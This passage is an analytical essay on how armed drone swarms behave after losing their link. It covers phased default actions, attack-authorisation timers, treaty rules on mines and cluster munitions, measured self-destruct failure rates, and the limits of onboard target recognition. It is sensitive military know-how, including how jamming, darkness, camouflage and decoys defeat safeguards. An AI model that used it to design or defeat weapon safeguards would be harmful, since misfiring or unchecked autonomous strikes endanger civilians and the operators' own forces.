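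| Self-destruct | The strike and the drone | Blast and falling fragments | Lowest | A reliable mechanism and empty ground below |

In Operation Spiderweb, some Ukrainian drones lost their signal, continued along a preplanned route using AI and detonated automatically on reaching the designated target, according to Ukraine's security service, quoted by Janes. The drones navigated with ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot popular with hobbyists, according to Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025). Continuing without a signal suits attacks on aircraft parked at a military airfield, because the aircraft seldom move and few civilians go near them. Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment, told 24 Kanal in August 2026 that Ukraine is using more drones that can finish an attack after jamming cuts the link.

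A ban on new targets matters mainly in a swarm or an area search, where software might otherwise send the drone after something else. The U.S. Department of Defense advises such a ban when communications fail, and adds that a person's approval of a target should expire after a time suited to the mission. The drone also needs a second default in case its target has gone, such as a truck that has driven away, because it must still come down somewhere.

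Holding means circling in case the link returns, which postpones the decision. Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* compares loitering munitions to airborne mines, except that their flight time limits how long they stay dangerous. The drones in the twenty-drone example have no battery to spare, so circling even once puts the target out of reach. Holding therefore ends the attack, and the drones come down wherever they are circling.

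A drone that returns needs a sensible destination as well as a correct stored route. Under the lost-link procedure Skydio (2024) published for its X10, the drone can use its cameras to return without GPS. If the pilot hasn't set a home point, the X10 flies to the last place where it tracked a subject. That is useful for someone filming a cyclist, but an armed drone with the same rule could land with its warhead beside the people it had been following.

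Some loitering munitions can land inert and fly again after refuelling, according to Brookings. Behind enemy lines, though, a soft landing gives the enemy a working drone. The U.S. Department of Defense's reasons for recovering a drone safely include protecting sensitive information and preventing others from reusing the drone.

Disarming stops the warhead from working as intended but doesn't make the drone harmless. Ignoring air resistance, a drone that cuts its motors 100 m up while flying at 25 m/s falls for about 4.5 seconds and lands about 110 m further on. It hits the ground at roughly 50 m/s, which could easily kill someone. The U.S. Department of Defense therefore suggests a "safe zone" for drones that crash by default.

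Self-destruction leaves the enemy the least to study or reuse. The department wants drones to self-destruct without damaging other drones or leaving unexploded ordnance, and to warn the operator first. A drone that has lost its link can't send that warning, and the operator can't cancel the explosion. If twenty drones lost contact together and exploded after the same delay, they would scatter fragments over anyone below.

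### What "fail-safe" means for a flying weapon

A fail-safe system enters a safe state when something breaks, like a lift with brakes that clamp when the power fails. The U.S. Department of Defense's glossary defines fail-safe as "reverting to a predicted or known safe state", and says that a system in a safe state can do no harm to people or other entities. An armed drone in the air can meet only the looser standard of acceptable risk that the department uses elsewhere in its guide. It can't just stop like a lift, because every way down brings a heavy object, and often explosives, to the ground.

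*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) calls autonomy a "fail-safe" when it lets a weapon finish its mission after losing contact, which is almost the opposite of what engineers mean by the word. This usage is about protecting the mission, while the engineering definition is meant to protect people. Engineers usually call a system that keeps working after a fault "fail-operational".

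No default action is safe throughout a flight. Just after launch, a self-destruct would go off above the drone's own crew, and cutting the motors would drop the warhead among them. Over a town on the way, landing and crashing are dangerous. Flying on harms nobody at that point, but near the target it completes the attack.

### Changing the default during the flight

A drone can have a different default for each phase. The table gives a cautious plan for the twenty-drone example, in which a drone waits 15 seconds before starting any default. The plan assumes that friendly troops occupy the first kilometre and that the target area covers the last two.

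| When the link is lost | Default action | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00–0:40 | Land in a clear field with the warhead unarmed | Friendly troops are below |
| 0:40–4:45 | Return with the warhead unarmed | The battery still covers the trip home |
| 4:45–8:40 | Fly to marked empty ground, disarm and land | Home is out of reach |
| 8:40–9:30 | Disarm and crash | Little battery or time remains to go elsewhere |
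| After 9:30 | The strike goes ahead | The wait ends after the last abort point |

The option to return ends at 4:45, before the halfway mark of 5:00, because the drones keep flying outward during the wait. A commander who cared more about completing the strike could have them continue from 4:45 onward.

Each drone must also work out which phase it is in. It would naturally use its position, but jamming may have blocked satellite navigation. A clock would still work, but elapsed time doesn't show how far the wind has carried the drone. Suppose there is a tailwind of 5 metres a second on the way out. A drone that loses its link at 4:45 is 9 km out by the time it turns around. It then has five minutes of battery and makes only 20 metres a second against the wind, so it comes down 3 km short of home, possibly on the enemy's side of the front.

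In a spread-out swarm, one burst of jamming can trigger different default actions at once. If eight drones fly 3 km ahead of the other twelve, they are two minutes further into the plan. If the link failed four minutes into the rear group's flight, those twelve would return home and the leading eight would fly to empty ground. Giving every drone the same default would make the swarm easier to predict, but some drones would then take an action that doesn't suit their position.

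### Proposals for swarms

There is little published advice on what armed swarms should do by default when they lose contact. One of the questions Longo lists for designers is what a swarm "keeps doing" after losing its operator. Wood and colleagues expect the behaviour of armed drones cut off from their swarm to be a core concern, but they don't recommend a default.

Civilian search and rescue offers a more specific scheme. Giacomossi, Yigit and colleagues (2026), in *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions*, give a drone different responses to three kinds of failure:

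- If the swarm loses only its ground station, the drones replan among themselves and keep working.
- If a drone loses the swarm's network, it returns to base.
- If its satellite navigation becomes too inaccurate, it lands.

When the whole swarm returns at once, each drone flies at a height reserved for it, which reduces the risk of collisions.

These rules would need changes before an armed swarm could use them. Searching on without supervision does little harm when drones are looking for a lost hiker, but armed drones looking for targets may attack the wrong people. Jamming satellite navigation could also bring a whole swarm down, with its warheads, at the edge of the jammed area.

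The scheme's most useful idea for weapons may be its safety monitor, a separate piece of hardware that can overrule the swarm software and force a return or landing. A fault in the task-assignment software therefore can't also disable that default. The U.S. Department of Defense similarly recommends keeping the abort function separate from AI software. Giacomossi and colleagues calculate that, if the flight computer fails about once in 10,000 hours, the monitor must catch more than 99.91 percent of dangerous faults to keep uncontrolled crashes below one per ten million flight hours. The design exists only on paper, and it is meant for drones heavier than 10 kg, which rules out most cheap attack drones.

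Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher writing for the Modern War Institute, suggests treating permission to attack separately from permission to fly. A weapon with a poor link or unreliable sensors would lose permission to attack but could still navigate, track a target, relay messages or return. Oktenli would withdraw permissions immediately and restore them slowly, so a link that returns for a second doesn't rearm the weapon. The weapon could still attack some classes of target if several independent onboard sensors agreed. The proposal suits reusable drones better than one-way drones, which have only a few minutes to use their remaining permissions before they must come down.

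### When stopping is better than continuing

Phases narrow the choice, but a commander still has to decide whether drones that can't get home should strike or stop. A simple model shows what the answer depends on. Let V be the value of a valid strike, H the harm of a wrong one, and q the probability that the strike has become wrong since the last contact. Continuing has an expected value of (1 − q)V − qH. If stopping has a value of zero, it is better when

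q > V / (V + H)

The probability q grows with time. Suppose changes that would make the strike wrong happen at random, on average once in 120 minutes. After t minutes without contact, the probability that at least one has happened is 1 − e^(−t/120). Setting this equal to V/(V + H) gives the break-even time:

t = 120 × ln(1 + V/H) minutes

In the example, the strike comes four minutes after the last contact, when q is 3.3 percent.

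| Harm of a wrong strike | Stop if q is above | Break-even time | Decision with four minutes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 times V | 10% | 12.6 minutes | Continue |
| 29.5 times V | 3.3% | 4 minutes | Either |
| 99 times V | 1% | 1.2 minutes | Stop |

Two commanders could agree on every fact about the drones, the jamming and the target, and still choose opposite defaults because they disagree about how bad a wrong strike would be. Someone makes that moral judgment before launch, even if nobody puts a number on it, and a crew that keeps the factory setting accepts the manufacturer's choice.

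The drones don't need to wait for the break-even time to pass, because at minute six they can already calculate that they will have been out of contact for four minutes when they strike. A commander who puts H at 99 times V would want them to stop at once, and would let the strike go ahead only if the link failed after about 8:48.

### Where the model fails

The 120-minute figure is invented, and a real crew would rarely have a reliable one. If H is nine times V, continuing is better only if relevant changes happen less often than once every 38 minutes. If H is 99 times V, they must happen less often than about once every 6.6 hours. An isolated fuel depot at night might meet the 6.6-hour condition, while a road beside a morning market might not meet even the 38-minute one. The rate can also jump during the flight, for example when an air-raid warning sends people running for shelter.

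The model also leaves out the chance that the strike was wrong from the start or that the software will attack the wrong object. Testing can help estimate the second risk, but *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a report from the Center for a New American Security, warns that designers often can't accurately predict the failure rates of complex systems.

Stopping can also do harm, for example if the drones crash into a crowded suburb. Let C be the harm from stopping, including injuries and lost drones. Stopping is better only when q is above (V + C)/(V + H). In the example, where H is 99 times V, continuing would be better if C were more than about 2.3 times V. Finding empty ground for the drones before launch lowers C, which makes stopping easier to justify.

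A swarm's errors may also be linked. Suppose each of the twenty drones makes a separate strike with a 3.3 percent chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, there is a 49 percent chance of at least one wrong strike, usually only one or two. If all the strikes depend on the same fact, such as whether a ceasefire has begun, there is a 3.3 percent chance that all twenty are wrong. The model scores both cases equally because each averages about 0.66 wrong strikes, but twenty wrong strikes at once could overwhelm the local hospital or restart the war. CNAS similarly says that a software fault can make many copies of an autonomous weapon fail in the same way at the same time, whereas people tend to make different mistakes.

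The most serious objection is to weighing V against H at all. In the model, a high enough V outweighs any harm, including an attack on a hospital or on soldiers who have surrendered. Many people think no military gain can justify such attacks. A commander could set a separate limit on the probability of those harms, regardless of the target's value. But that limit can't be zero if the drones are to fly at all, so someone still has to decide before launch how much risk to accept.

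## Timers that end an attack

A commander can limit the risk of a wrong strike by setting a timer before launch to end the attack. The timer keeps running through jamming that defeats most other safeguards.

Besides an expiring authorisation or a self-destruct, a weapon can rely on self-deactivation, becoming inert when a part it needs runs out. *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), an international agreement on land mines usually called Amended Protocol II, defines this as the "irreversible exhaustion of a component", such as a battery. A drone's rechargeable battery fits this definition poorly, because whoever finds the drone can recharge or replace the battery.

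| Timer | What happens when it runs out | What remains | Can the operator undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiring authorisation | The drone may no longer attack | A flying drone with a warhead | Yes, if the design allows a late renewal |
| Self-destruct | The munition explodes | Fragments | No |
| Self-deactivation | A part the munition needs runs out | An intact body full of explosive | No |

### Permission that lapses unless someone renews it

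Spacecraft engineers have long used a similar device, the command-loss timer, a countdown that starts over every time a valid command arrives from Earth. If it reaches zero, the receiver may have failed, so the software tries to restore contact, for example by switching to a spare radio. According to NASA, the timer on the two STEREO spacecraft, which observe the Sun, forces a restart after 72 hours without contact.

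On a weapon, the same countdown can end permission to attack. In the twenty-drone example, the link fails at minute six. If the operator renews a two-minute authorisation at that moment, it expires at minute eight, when the drones are still 3 km from the target, so they do not strike. A five-minute authorisation would last until minute eleven, a minute after impact, so it would not prevent the strike.

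The timer also stops drones that a stop order can't reach. Once the operator stops renewing permission, every drone with a working timer loses it within two minutes, including any behind a hill or cut off from the rest of the swarm. An enemy can also make the timers expire by jamming the renewals.

A spacecraft's timer restarts on any valid command. If an armed drone's attack timer did the same, an order to change altitude would extend the permission to attack, so only a dedicated renewal message should restart it. If the ground station sends renewals automatically, they show that the radio works but not that a person still wants the attack. Requiring the operator to press a button for each renewal would fix this, but it would add a task during the busiest part of the flight.

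If each drone in a swarm restarts its full two minutes whenever a neighbour relays a renewal, copies of one old message could keep the swarm authorised long after the operator has stopped sending renewals. The ground station can prevent this by stamping each renewal with its expiry time, so that a late copy does not extend the authorisation.

### How long the timer should run

A short timer stops a mistaken attack sooner but also cancels more valid ones, because links often drop out briefly for harmless reasons. If outage lengths follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 20 seconds, the share lasting longer than t seconds is e^(−t/20), so short outages are common and long ones increasingly rare. The table shows this share and the chance that at least one of five outages in a flight outlasts the timer.

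| Timer | Outages that outlast it | At least one in five outages | Distance flown before it lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 37% | 90% | 0.5 km |
| 60 seconds | 5% | 23% | 1.5 km |
| 120 seconds | 0.25% | 1.2% | 3 km |

Each 46 seconds added to the timer cuts the share of outages that outlast it by a factor of ten. On these figures, a two-minute timer looks like a good trade-off, since it wastes about one flight in eighty.

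Lengthening the timer helps less under jamming, because jamming may last until the strike. If nine in ten outages follow the distribution above and the tenth comes from a jammer that runs until the attack ends, about 14 percent of outages outlast a 60-second timer and 10 percent outlast a 120-second one. A longer timer cannot reduce that share below 10 percent unless it also outlasts the attack. The longer an outage lasts, however, the more likely it is that a jammer is responsible. In this example, the probability is 23 percent after 20 seconds and 98 percent after two minutes.

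In the twenty-drone example, the jammer sits at the target and the link always fails at minute six, four minutes before impact. Any timer shorter than four minutes cancels every attack on the target, sound or mistaken. A longer timer stops none of these attacks, but it would still stop one whose link failed much earlier, because the timer's length is the longest possible gap between the last renewal and the strike. The acceptable gap depends on the harm a wrong strike would do.

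The operator can vary the length of each authorisation. Renewals could last 30 seconds over a town, where a mistake would be worst. Just before the expected jamming, the operator could check the target again and send a single authorisation long enough to cover the rest of the attack. This gives up the main benefit of the timer, so it suits a fuel depot better than a busy road.

### What treaties require of mines and bomblets

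More than a century ago, navies faced the problem of weapons that stay dangerous after their users lose control of them. *Hague Convention VIII relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* (1907) forbids unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them "ceases to control them". The hour starts when control ends, just as a drone's lost-link timer starts when the link is lost. The convention also requires anchored mines to become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes once they miss. The torpedo rule is the closest parallel to the case of a one-way drone whose target is gone when it arrives.

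The convention had large gaps. States whose mines did not comply had only to convert them "as soon as possible", and the rules bind only if every country in the war is a party. A legal history, *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, concludes that for this reason the rules have never strictly applied in any war since 1907. The rules also do not cover modern influence mines, which a ship can set off without touching them. They have still shaped customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states generally.

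Amended Protocol II sets failure limits for anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter, and for hand-laid ones outside marked and guarded areas. Designers must ensure that no more than 10 percent of activated mines fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and must add a back-up self-deactivation feature so that no more than one in a thousand still works as a mine after 120 days. If exactly 10 percent fail to self-destruct, the back-up can fail in only 1 percent of those. For other scattered mines, such as anti-tank mines, the protocol requires similar features only "to the extent feasible" and gives no failure rate.

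The *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008) bans weapons that scatter small explosive submunitions, or bomblets, but exempts designs with all of five features:

- fewer than ten submunitions;
- a weight of more than 4 kg for each submunition;
- the ability of each to detect and engage a single target object;
- an electronic self-destruction mechanism in each;
- an electronic self-deactivating feature in each.

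The convention sets no failure rate, and timers alone don't exempt a weapon. A weapon with twelve submunitions remains banned even if every self-destruct mechanism works. Diplomats wrote all three treaties for other weapons, so the numbers in them are useful as precedents but don't bind most attack drones.

### Promised and measured failure rates

During the negotiations on cluster munitions, several governments argued for accepting any bomblet with a self-destruct mechanism. Their best example was the M85, an Israeli-made artillery bomblet with a claimed failure rate below 1 percent. In *M85*, King, Dullum and Østern (2007) compared that claim with tests in Norway and with the bomblets Israel had fired into southern Lebanon in 2006. The Norwegian tests left 104 of 9,408 bomblets unexploded, a rate of 1.11 percent. At the three Lebanese sites with enough evidence for a firm figure, the rate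 was between 9.6 and 12.2 percent.

The way the mechanism works explains much of this. As the M85 arms itself in flight, it lights a slow-burning fuse that should set off the detonator after 15 seconds if the impact has not. A bomblet damaged as it leaves the shell may never arm, and then neither the impact fuze nor the self-destruct can work. Both also use the same detonator, so if it is faulty, both fail.

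Only 35 of the 9,408 bomblets in the Norwegian tests relied on the self-destruct back-up, because the ground was hard gravel, which favours the impact fuze. The back-up worked in 26 of them. Without it the failure rate would have been 1.38 percent, so it removed about a fifth of the duds. Three sites are a small sample, and Norwegian People's Aid's *Notice of Re-release* shows that the study's publisher firmly opposes such weapons. But King and colleagues left out bomblets from containers that had failed to open properly, and including them would have raised the failure rate.

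American self-destructing mines show a similar gap. The Department of Defense put the reliability of their self-destruct feature at 99.99 percent, according to *Military Operations* (2002), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. US forces used about 118,000 of these mines in the 1991 Gulf War. At that rate, about 12 should have failed, but a contractor clearing one of seven sectors in Kuwait reported finding 1,977.

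That count has errors. It includes 746 duds of one anti-tank type, though the military reports firing only 432 of that type. Without those 746, the count is still about a hundred times the expected number of failures. The Department of Defense also objected that the auditors' draft confused unexploded ordnance in general with landmines and so made the mines look less reliable. According to the US Army field manual, which GAO quotes, 2 to 5 percent of the mines fail to self-destruct as intended.

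| Weapon | Promised failure rate | Measured or reported |
|---|---|---|
| M85 bomblet | Below 1% | 1.11% in Norwegian tests, about 10% in Lebanon |
| US self-destructing mines | 0.01% | 2–5% in the Army manual, 1,977 duds in one Kuwaiti sector (disputed) |

Unlike these weapons, a drone doesn't have to survive being fired from a gun, and an electronic timer is less fragile than a burning fuse. The shared detonator is a more relevant warning for drones, because a fault that makes the warhead fail on impact will probably disable the self-destruct too if both rely on the same battery, computer or fuze.

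### Proving that a timer works

It takes many trials to show that a timer rarely fails. If a timer fails once in 1,000 uses, the chance that n trials all succeed is 0.999ⁿ. This falls below 5 percent at 2,995 trials, so a tester who has seen that many without a failure can claim, with 95 percent confidence, that the true rate is below one in 1,000. A test of 1,000 trials is too short to support that claim, even if none fail. In tables that King and colleagues calculated, a single failure raises the requirement to 4,742 trials, and two raise it to 6,294.

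Even with a proven failure rate of one in 1,000 per timer, a swarm of twenty has a 2 percent chance of at least one failure, because 1 − 0.999²⁰ is 0.02. Across fifty attacks in which every drone had to rely on its timer, that chance would reach 63 percent. To reduce a single swarm's risk to one in 1,000, each timer would have to fail no more than once in 20,000 uses, and proving that would take about 60,000 trials without a failure. These figures assume independent failures, so they don't cover a software fault shared by the whole swarm.

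Engineers can run an electronic timer thousands of times on a bench without destroying anything, so it is much cheaper to test than a bomblet. But a bench test covers only the electronics. It doesn't show that a drone diving at full speed will turn away when the timer runs out, and strictly speaking, the results apply only to the software version tested.

Trials also don't show what happens under other conditions. The US military tested almost 67,000 self-destructing mines on a proving ground and reported that none was live afterwards. By the arithmetic above, this result supports the claim of extreme reliability on that proving ground, with a failure rate below one in 22,000. GAO lists many conditions that differ in the field, including sand, snow, vegetation, slopes and extreme temperatures. For drones, the list would also include jamming, which tests of the timer should reproduce because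 jamming is the reason for having one.

### When the clock goes wrong

Clock drift is rarely the problem with these timers. The best quartz clocks gain or lose about a billionth of a second in an hour, according to a University of Hawaii text on spacecraft. A drone's clock could be a million times less accurate and still be off by only about a thousandth of a second after an hour.

Software faults are more serious. NASA's *Redundant Verification of Critical Command Timing* (1997) describes a spacecraft with a defective countdown timer. Engineers had written a correction, but the team left it out of a software upload. The thrusters kept firing after they should have shut down, and the mission ended. The project had planned an independent "watchdog" timer to guard against this kind of fault but never found the resources to build it.

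On an armed drone, the same mistake could produce a permission to attack that never lapses. A restart in flight could have a similar effect if the computer loses the old countdown and begins a new one. After a restart, the drone should have no permission to attack until it receives a new renewal.

A second timer on separate hardware makes it less likely that a drone will continue an attack it should end, but it also cancels more valid attacks. Suppose each timer fails to stop a drone once in 1,000 uses and wrongly stops it once in 100. If either timer can end the attack and their faults are independent, both fail to stop the drone only once in a million uses, but the chance of a false stop nearly doubles, to about 2 percent.

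If a self-destruct timer stops an attack by mistake, the drone explodes at the wrong time. GAO describes a test of the US Volcano mine system in which 66 of 564 mines failed, six of them by exploding early. If drones self-destructed early at the same rate, about 1 percent, a swarm of twenty would have a 19 percent chance of at least one early explosion, possibly above its own crew. Self-destruct times also vary by design. According to the Army manual, mines self-destruct at 80 to 100 percent of the set time, so crews have to plan around the earliest possible time. A mine set for four hours may explode after three hours and 12 minutes.

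A timer can also work as intended and still lead to a loss. In 2014, controllers tested the 72-hour timer on the STEREO-B spacecraft by deliberately staying silent, to prepare for more than three months in which the Sun would block contact. Its twin spacecraft had already passed the same test. STEREO-B restarted on schedule, but according to SpaceNews, a motion sensor then supplied wrong data and the spacecraft lost control of its orientation. Controllers did not hear from it again for nearly two years. Similarly, a drone's authorisation could lapse on time and the drone could then fail to land properly.

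### Debris and unexploded warheads

Even a small charge makes self-destruction dangerous to people nearby. The M85 holds at most 50 grams of explosive, and King and colleagues put the lethal range of its fragments at 10 to 12 metres. Most attack drones carry far more explosive than that.

Self-deactivation avoids the blast but can take a long time. Suppose a drone lands with two minutes of flight left in its battery. If the motors draw 200 watts and the fuze electronics draw one watt, the remaining charge would power the fuze for almost seven hours. Designers can shorten the wait by giving the fuze its own small battery or by draining the remaining charge on landing.

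An inert fuze still sits next to live explosive. Some manufacturers called M85 duds that had never armed "non-hazardous". Norwegian researchers collected 93 of these duds and ran them in a cement mixer for up to half an hour to imitate rough handling and transport. They expected none to explode, but 18 did.

A small failure rate can also leave many duds when armies use weapons in large numbers. Norwegian People's Aid calculates that even a 1 percent failure rate would have left roughly 40,000 duds in southern Lebanon in 2006. If an army launched 200,000 attack drones a month, a tenth of them reached the end of their timers, and 1 percent of those timers failed, 200 live warheads a month would be left in places nobody had chosen, with no link to report their locations.

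People who find such a drone can't tell from the outside whether its timer has failed or is still running. Disposal teams wait 22 days before approaching one family of US mines, whose longest timer setting is 15 days. That precaution depends on knowing the settings, and a farmer or enemy engineer who finds a drone usually won't know them.

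## Abort conditions set before launch

Most pre-set abort conditions use the drone's position, camera or fault reports, so unlike a timer, they can stop some mistaken attacks while letting sound ones continue. Guided missiles have used such conditions for decades.

### Missiles that abort when the target doesn't match

Planners load images into a cruise missile such as the American Tomahawk, and its software compares them with what the onboard sensor picks up. According to The War Zone, such missiles usually look for one specific target in one area and abort if the match isn't good enough. Newer software can find the target in conditions that would have made older missiles abort or miss. This allows some sound attacks to succeed that would otherwise have failed, but it also makes the outcome depend more on the software identifying the target correctly.

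Britain's Brimstone, an anti-armour missile launched from jets, searches for vehicles with its own radar. *The Royal Air Force's New Precision Strike Weapon* (Mulholland, 2006) lists the settings a crew can enter: the target's position, where to start and stop searching, where to self-destruct, and the type of attack. Because the missile doesn't search before the starting point, it can fly over friendly vehicles without attacking them. If it finds nothing by the end of the search area, which CSIS calls a "kill box", it flies on and destroys itself.

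Mulholland's briefing mentions a data link only as a future improvement, so these settings were the main way to keep a missile from attacking the wrong vehicle after launch. In the 2005 trials, 21 of 22 missiles hit, but this figure doesn't measure how often Brimstone would have rejected a bus.

### What a drone can check alone

The table lists seven conditions that a drone can check without contact. If the answer to any test is no, the drone takes the action shown.

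| Condition | Input | Test | Action if the answer is no | How the check can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geographic boundary | Estimated position | Are the drone and its aim point inside the permitted area? | Turn back or disarm | Drift or a false satellite signal shifts the estimate |
| Time window | Clock | Is the time between the set start and end? | Wait, or stop if the window has closed | People don't keep to the expected timetable |
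| Match with the assigned target | Camera or radar image, stored description | Does the object match the assigned one? | Keep searching, then take the default action | A similar object passes, or the target's appearance has changed |
| Classifier confidence | Score from the recognition software | Is the score above the threshold? | Leave the object alone | The software gives a wrong object a high score |
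| Number of strikes | Count of attacks so far | Is the swarm still under its limit? | Attack nothing more | Separated groups keep separate counts |
| People or protected objects | Ordinary or thermal camera | Is the area free of people, ambulances and other protected objects? | Break off the attack | Roofs, darkness or smoke hide people |
| Health of sensors and navigation | Fault reports, light level, disagreement between instruments | Are the instruments good enough for the other checks? | Withdraw permission to attack | A working camera in the dark reports no fault |

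A boundary check has to act before the drone reaches the boundary. Suppose the permitted area is a circle with a radius of 500 m, the drone needs 75 m to turn, and its position estimate is accurate to 50 m. The drone must therefore start turning 125 m inside the boundary, which leaves 56 percent of the area usable. If the drone has lost satellite navigation and its position estimate may be off by 300 m, as in the earlier example, the margin grows to 375 m and only 6 percent of the area is usable. A commander could draw a larger circle, but it might include a village.

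A detector's confidence score isn't the probability that it is right. In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) tuned the confidence thresholds of three person detectors on the same aerial photographs to balance missed people against false alarms, and the best thresholds were 0.45, 0.65 and 0.99. A rule such as "attack only above 0.9" therefore means little until someone has tested the particular detector it applies to.

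Limits on the number of strikes also have a precedent in Brimstone. Army Technology reports that the missile's software makes it less likely that several missiles will hit the same vehicle, and that the launching aircraft can assign each missile a numbered place in the sequence of valid targets. In a swarm, enforcing a shared limit depends on the links between drones. If jamming splits a swarm with a limit of ten strikes into two groups, each group could make ten. The crew could instead give ten particular drones permission for one strike each, but then the others couldn't replace any that the enemy shot down.

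Each added check also stops some valid attacks. If seven independent checks each wrongly stopped 3 percent of valid attacks, together they would stop about 19 percent.

### Why most aborts can be mistaken

Suppose civilians are present in 20 of 1,000 attacks, and a detector that triggers an abort catches 90 percent of those cases but raises a false alarm in 5 percent of the other 980. It stops 18 of the 20 attacks that would have endangered civilians, along with 49 valid ones, so only 27 percent of the 67 aborts are correct.

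The detector is fairly accurate, but valid attacks outnumber those with civilians present by 49 to 1, so even a small error rate on valid attacks produces more false aborts than correct ones. If civilians were present in 200 of the 1,000 attacks, the same detector would stop 180 of those and 40 valid ones, and 82 percent of its aborts would be correct.

A crew fighting where civilians are rare would be tempted to loosen the check. Nearly three out of four aborts waste a drone and leave an enemy target intact, possibly one that is firing at the crew's own side. The benefit is much harder to notice, because nobody sees the deaths an abort prevented. If the link is down, the crew may not know why the drone turned away.

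If the crew raised the threshold for an alarm, the system might catch 70 percent of the cases with civilians and have a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, as the table shows.

| Setting | Attacks with civilians stopped | Valid attacks stopped | Aborts that are right | Attacks with civilians that go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 18 | 49 | 27% | 2 |
| Looser | 14 | About 10 | 59% | 6 |
| Check switched off | 0 | 0 | – | 20 |

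The looser check lets three times as many attacks go ahead with civilians present. It still looks better to the crew, because 39 more valid attacks go ahead and more than half of its aborts are now right. In the earlier model, where V is the value of a valid strike and H the harm of a wrong one, the original setting is better only if H is more than about 9.8 times V. A commander who put H at 9 times V would therefore loosen the check, and one who put it at 99 times V would keep the original setting.

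A setting chosen in one place can also be dangerous in another. If the crew moved to a town where civilians were present in 200 of every 1,000 attacks and kept the looser setting, 60 of those 200 attacks would go ahead instead of 20.

### Recognition in bad light, under camouflage and in new places

The 90 percent detection rate in the example is invented, and real rates can change sharply with conditions. Vinaykumar and Kamasani tested their three detectors on two public sets of search-and-rescue photographs, one taken from high altitude and one from lower. They added nine simulated conditions, each at three strengths. They kept every threshold at the value chosen on clear images, because a drone in flight can't retune itself for the weather. The table gives the range across the three detectors at the highest strength.

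| Condition | People found, high altitude | People found, lower altitude |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 75–79% | 88–89% |
| Rain | 0–6% | 78–86% |
| Smoke | 15–41% | 30–39% |
| Dust | 7–10% | 5–16% |
| Low light | 0% | 0% |

The two rain results don't show an effect of altitude, because the simulated streaks were much larger in the high-altitude images. The low-light result is more troubling, because none of the detectors found anyone at about 1/22 of the original light, which is dim dusk rather than full darkness.

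One of the detectors also found only 2 of 759 people in 300 real night photographs from drones. This may be partly because the photographs showed lit city streets, while the detector had trained on staged rescues. Further training on artificially darkened images raised the share of people found in simulated dusk to between 6 and 19 percent, depending on the detector, but this detector still found only 4 people in the real night photographs.

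A detector that finds nobody gives the same result whether the street is empty or too dark for it to see people. If the drone attacks whenever the detector finds nobody, darkness removes the safeguard without warning, and the crew might notice only that there are fewer unwanted aborts. Glare can instead cause false alarms, and in one test it raised a detector's total from 33 to 655.

Vinaykumar and Kamasani point out that a drone can cheaply measure the light around it. A sensor-health condition could use this measurement to forbid attacks when the light is too dim for the person detector. That would rule out many night attacks unless the drone also had a thermal camera. Thermal cameras work without visible light, but *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026) notes that infrared images also vary with place, time of day and weather, which makes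 it hard for recognition software developed in one setting to work in another.

Unfamiliar surroundings can mislead software that recognises vehicles. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained a network on radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle on sandstone and bare soil. It named the right type in 96.8 percent of new images from those two scenes, but in only 22.8 percent of images from a factory, a city and woodland. With the background blanked out in both training and testing, accuracy in the new scenes rose to 30.8 percent, so the background had caused some of the errors.

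In another test, Shaya blanked out the vehicles instead. The network still named the right vehicle type 63.3 percent of the time in familiar scenes, compared with 2.5 percent for guessing. Software trained on launchers parked in fields might similarly learn features of the fields.

Accuracy also depends on the viewing angle. It averaged 57 percent when the nearest training images came from an angle 15 degrees away, and 26 percent when the gap was 45 degrees. A diving drone's view of its target can change by that much within seconds. When Shaya left a few vehicle types out of the training images at the test angle, the network mostly mistook them for types it had trained on at that angle. If a drone's software behaves the same way, it may label an unfamiliar aid truck as something on the target list. But telling 40 vehicles apart is harder than telling a tank from a bus, so the error rate would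 probably be lower in a simpler task.

Camouflage causes similar confusion. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) at the Dutch research organisation TNO trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage. For both finding and naming the vehicles, it scored 86.6 out of 100 on uncamouflaged vehicles and 56.8 on camouflaged ones, with branches and leaves causing the largest drop. When the researchers used AI to add camouflage to some of the training photographs, the score on camouflaged vehicles rose to 69.9.

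The test photographs were mostly close-ups from the ground, in which the vehicles were still easy to see, so the software's main difficulty was telling similar types apart. Confusing two of the types pictured, the Russian T-90 tank and the German Leopard 2, could lead a drone to attack its own side. From the air, a drone might also fail to find the vehicle at all, which would waste the flight but harm nobody at the target.

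Published figures on decoys are harder to find. A good decoy passes the match test, and a higher confidence threshold may not help because decoy makers aim for a high score. The War Zone suggests that software could separate moving vehicles from still ones to avoid attacking wrecks. This would also reject inflatable launchers, but with them any real launcher that was parked.

### One error in twenty drones

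Copies of the same software tend to make the same mistake on similar images because they apply the same learned patterns. If one drone fails to detect a group of children at dusk, the other nineteen will probably miss them too. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating critical engineering work, reports that the nuclear industry's established defence against such shared faults is to use systems with different designs.

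Vinaykumar and Kamasani's results suggest that combining different detector designs might help, within limits. In mild low light, one detector still found 45 percent of the people in the high-altitude photographs, while another found none, so a swarm carrying both would have a chance of noticing someone. At the strongest setting, all three designs failed. They had also trained on the same photographs, so they may have shared the same gaps. A thermal camera would add more variety than another program using the same camera.

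The swarm also needs a rule for combining its drones' alarms. Suppose each of twenty drones has an independent 5 percent chance of a false alarm during a valid attack. If any single alarm stops the whole swarm, false alarms will stop 64 percent of valid attacks. Requiring three drones to agree cuts this to about 8 percent, but then a child visible to only one drone won't stop the attack. Letting each drone stop only itself avoids both problems, provided the others don't take over its target.

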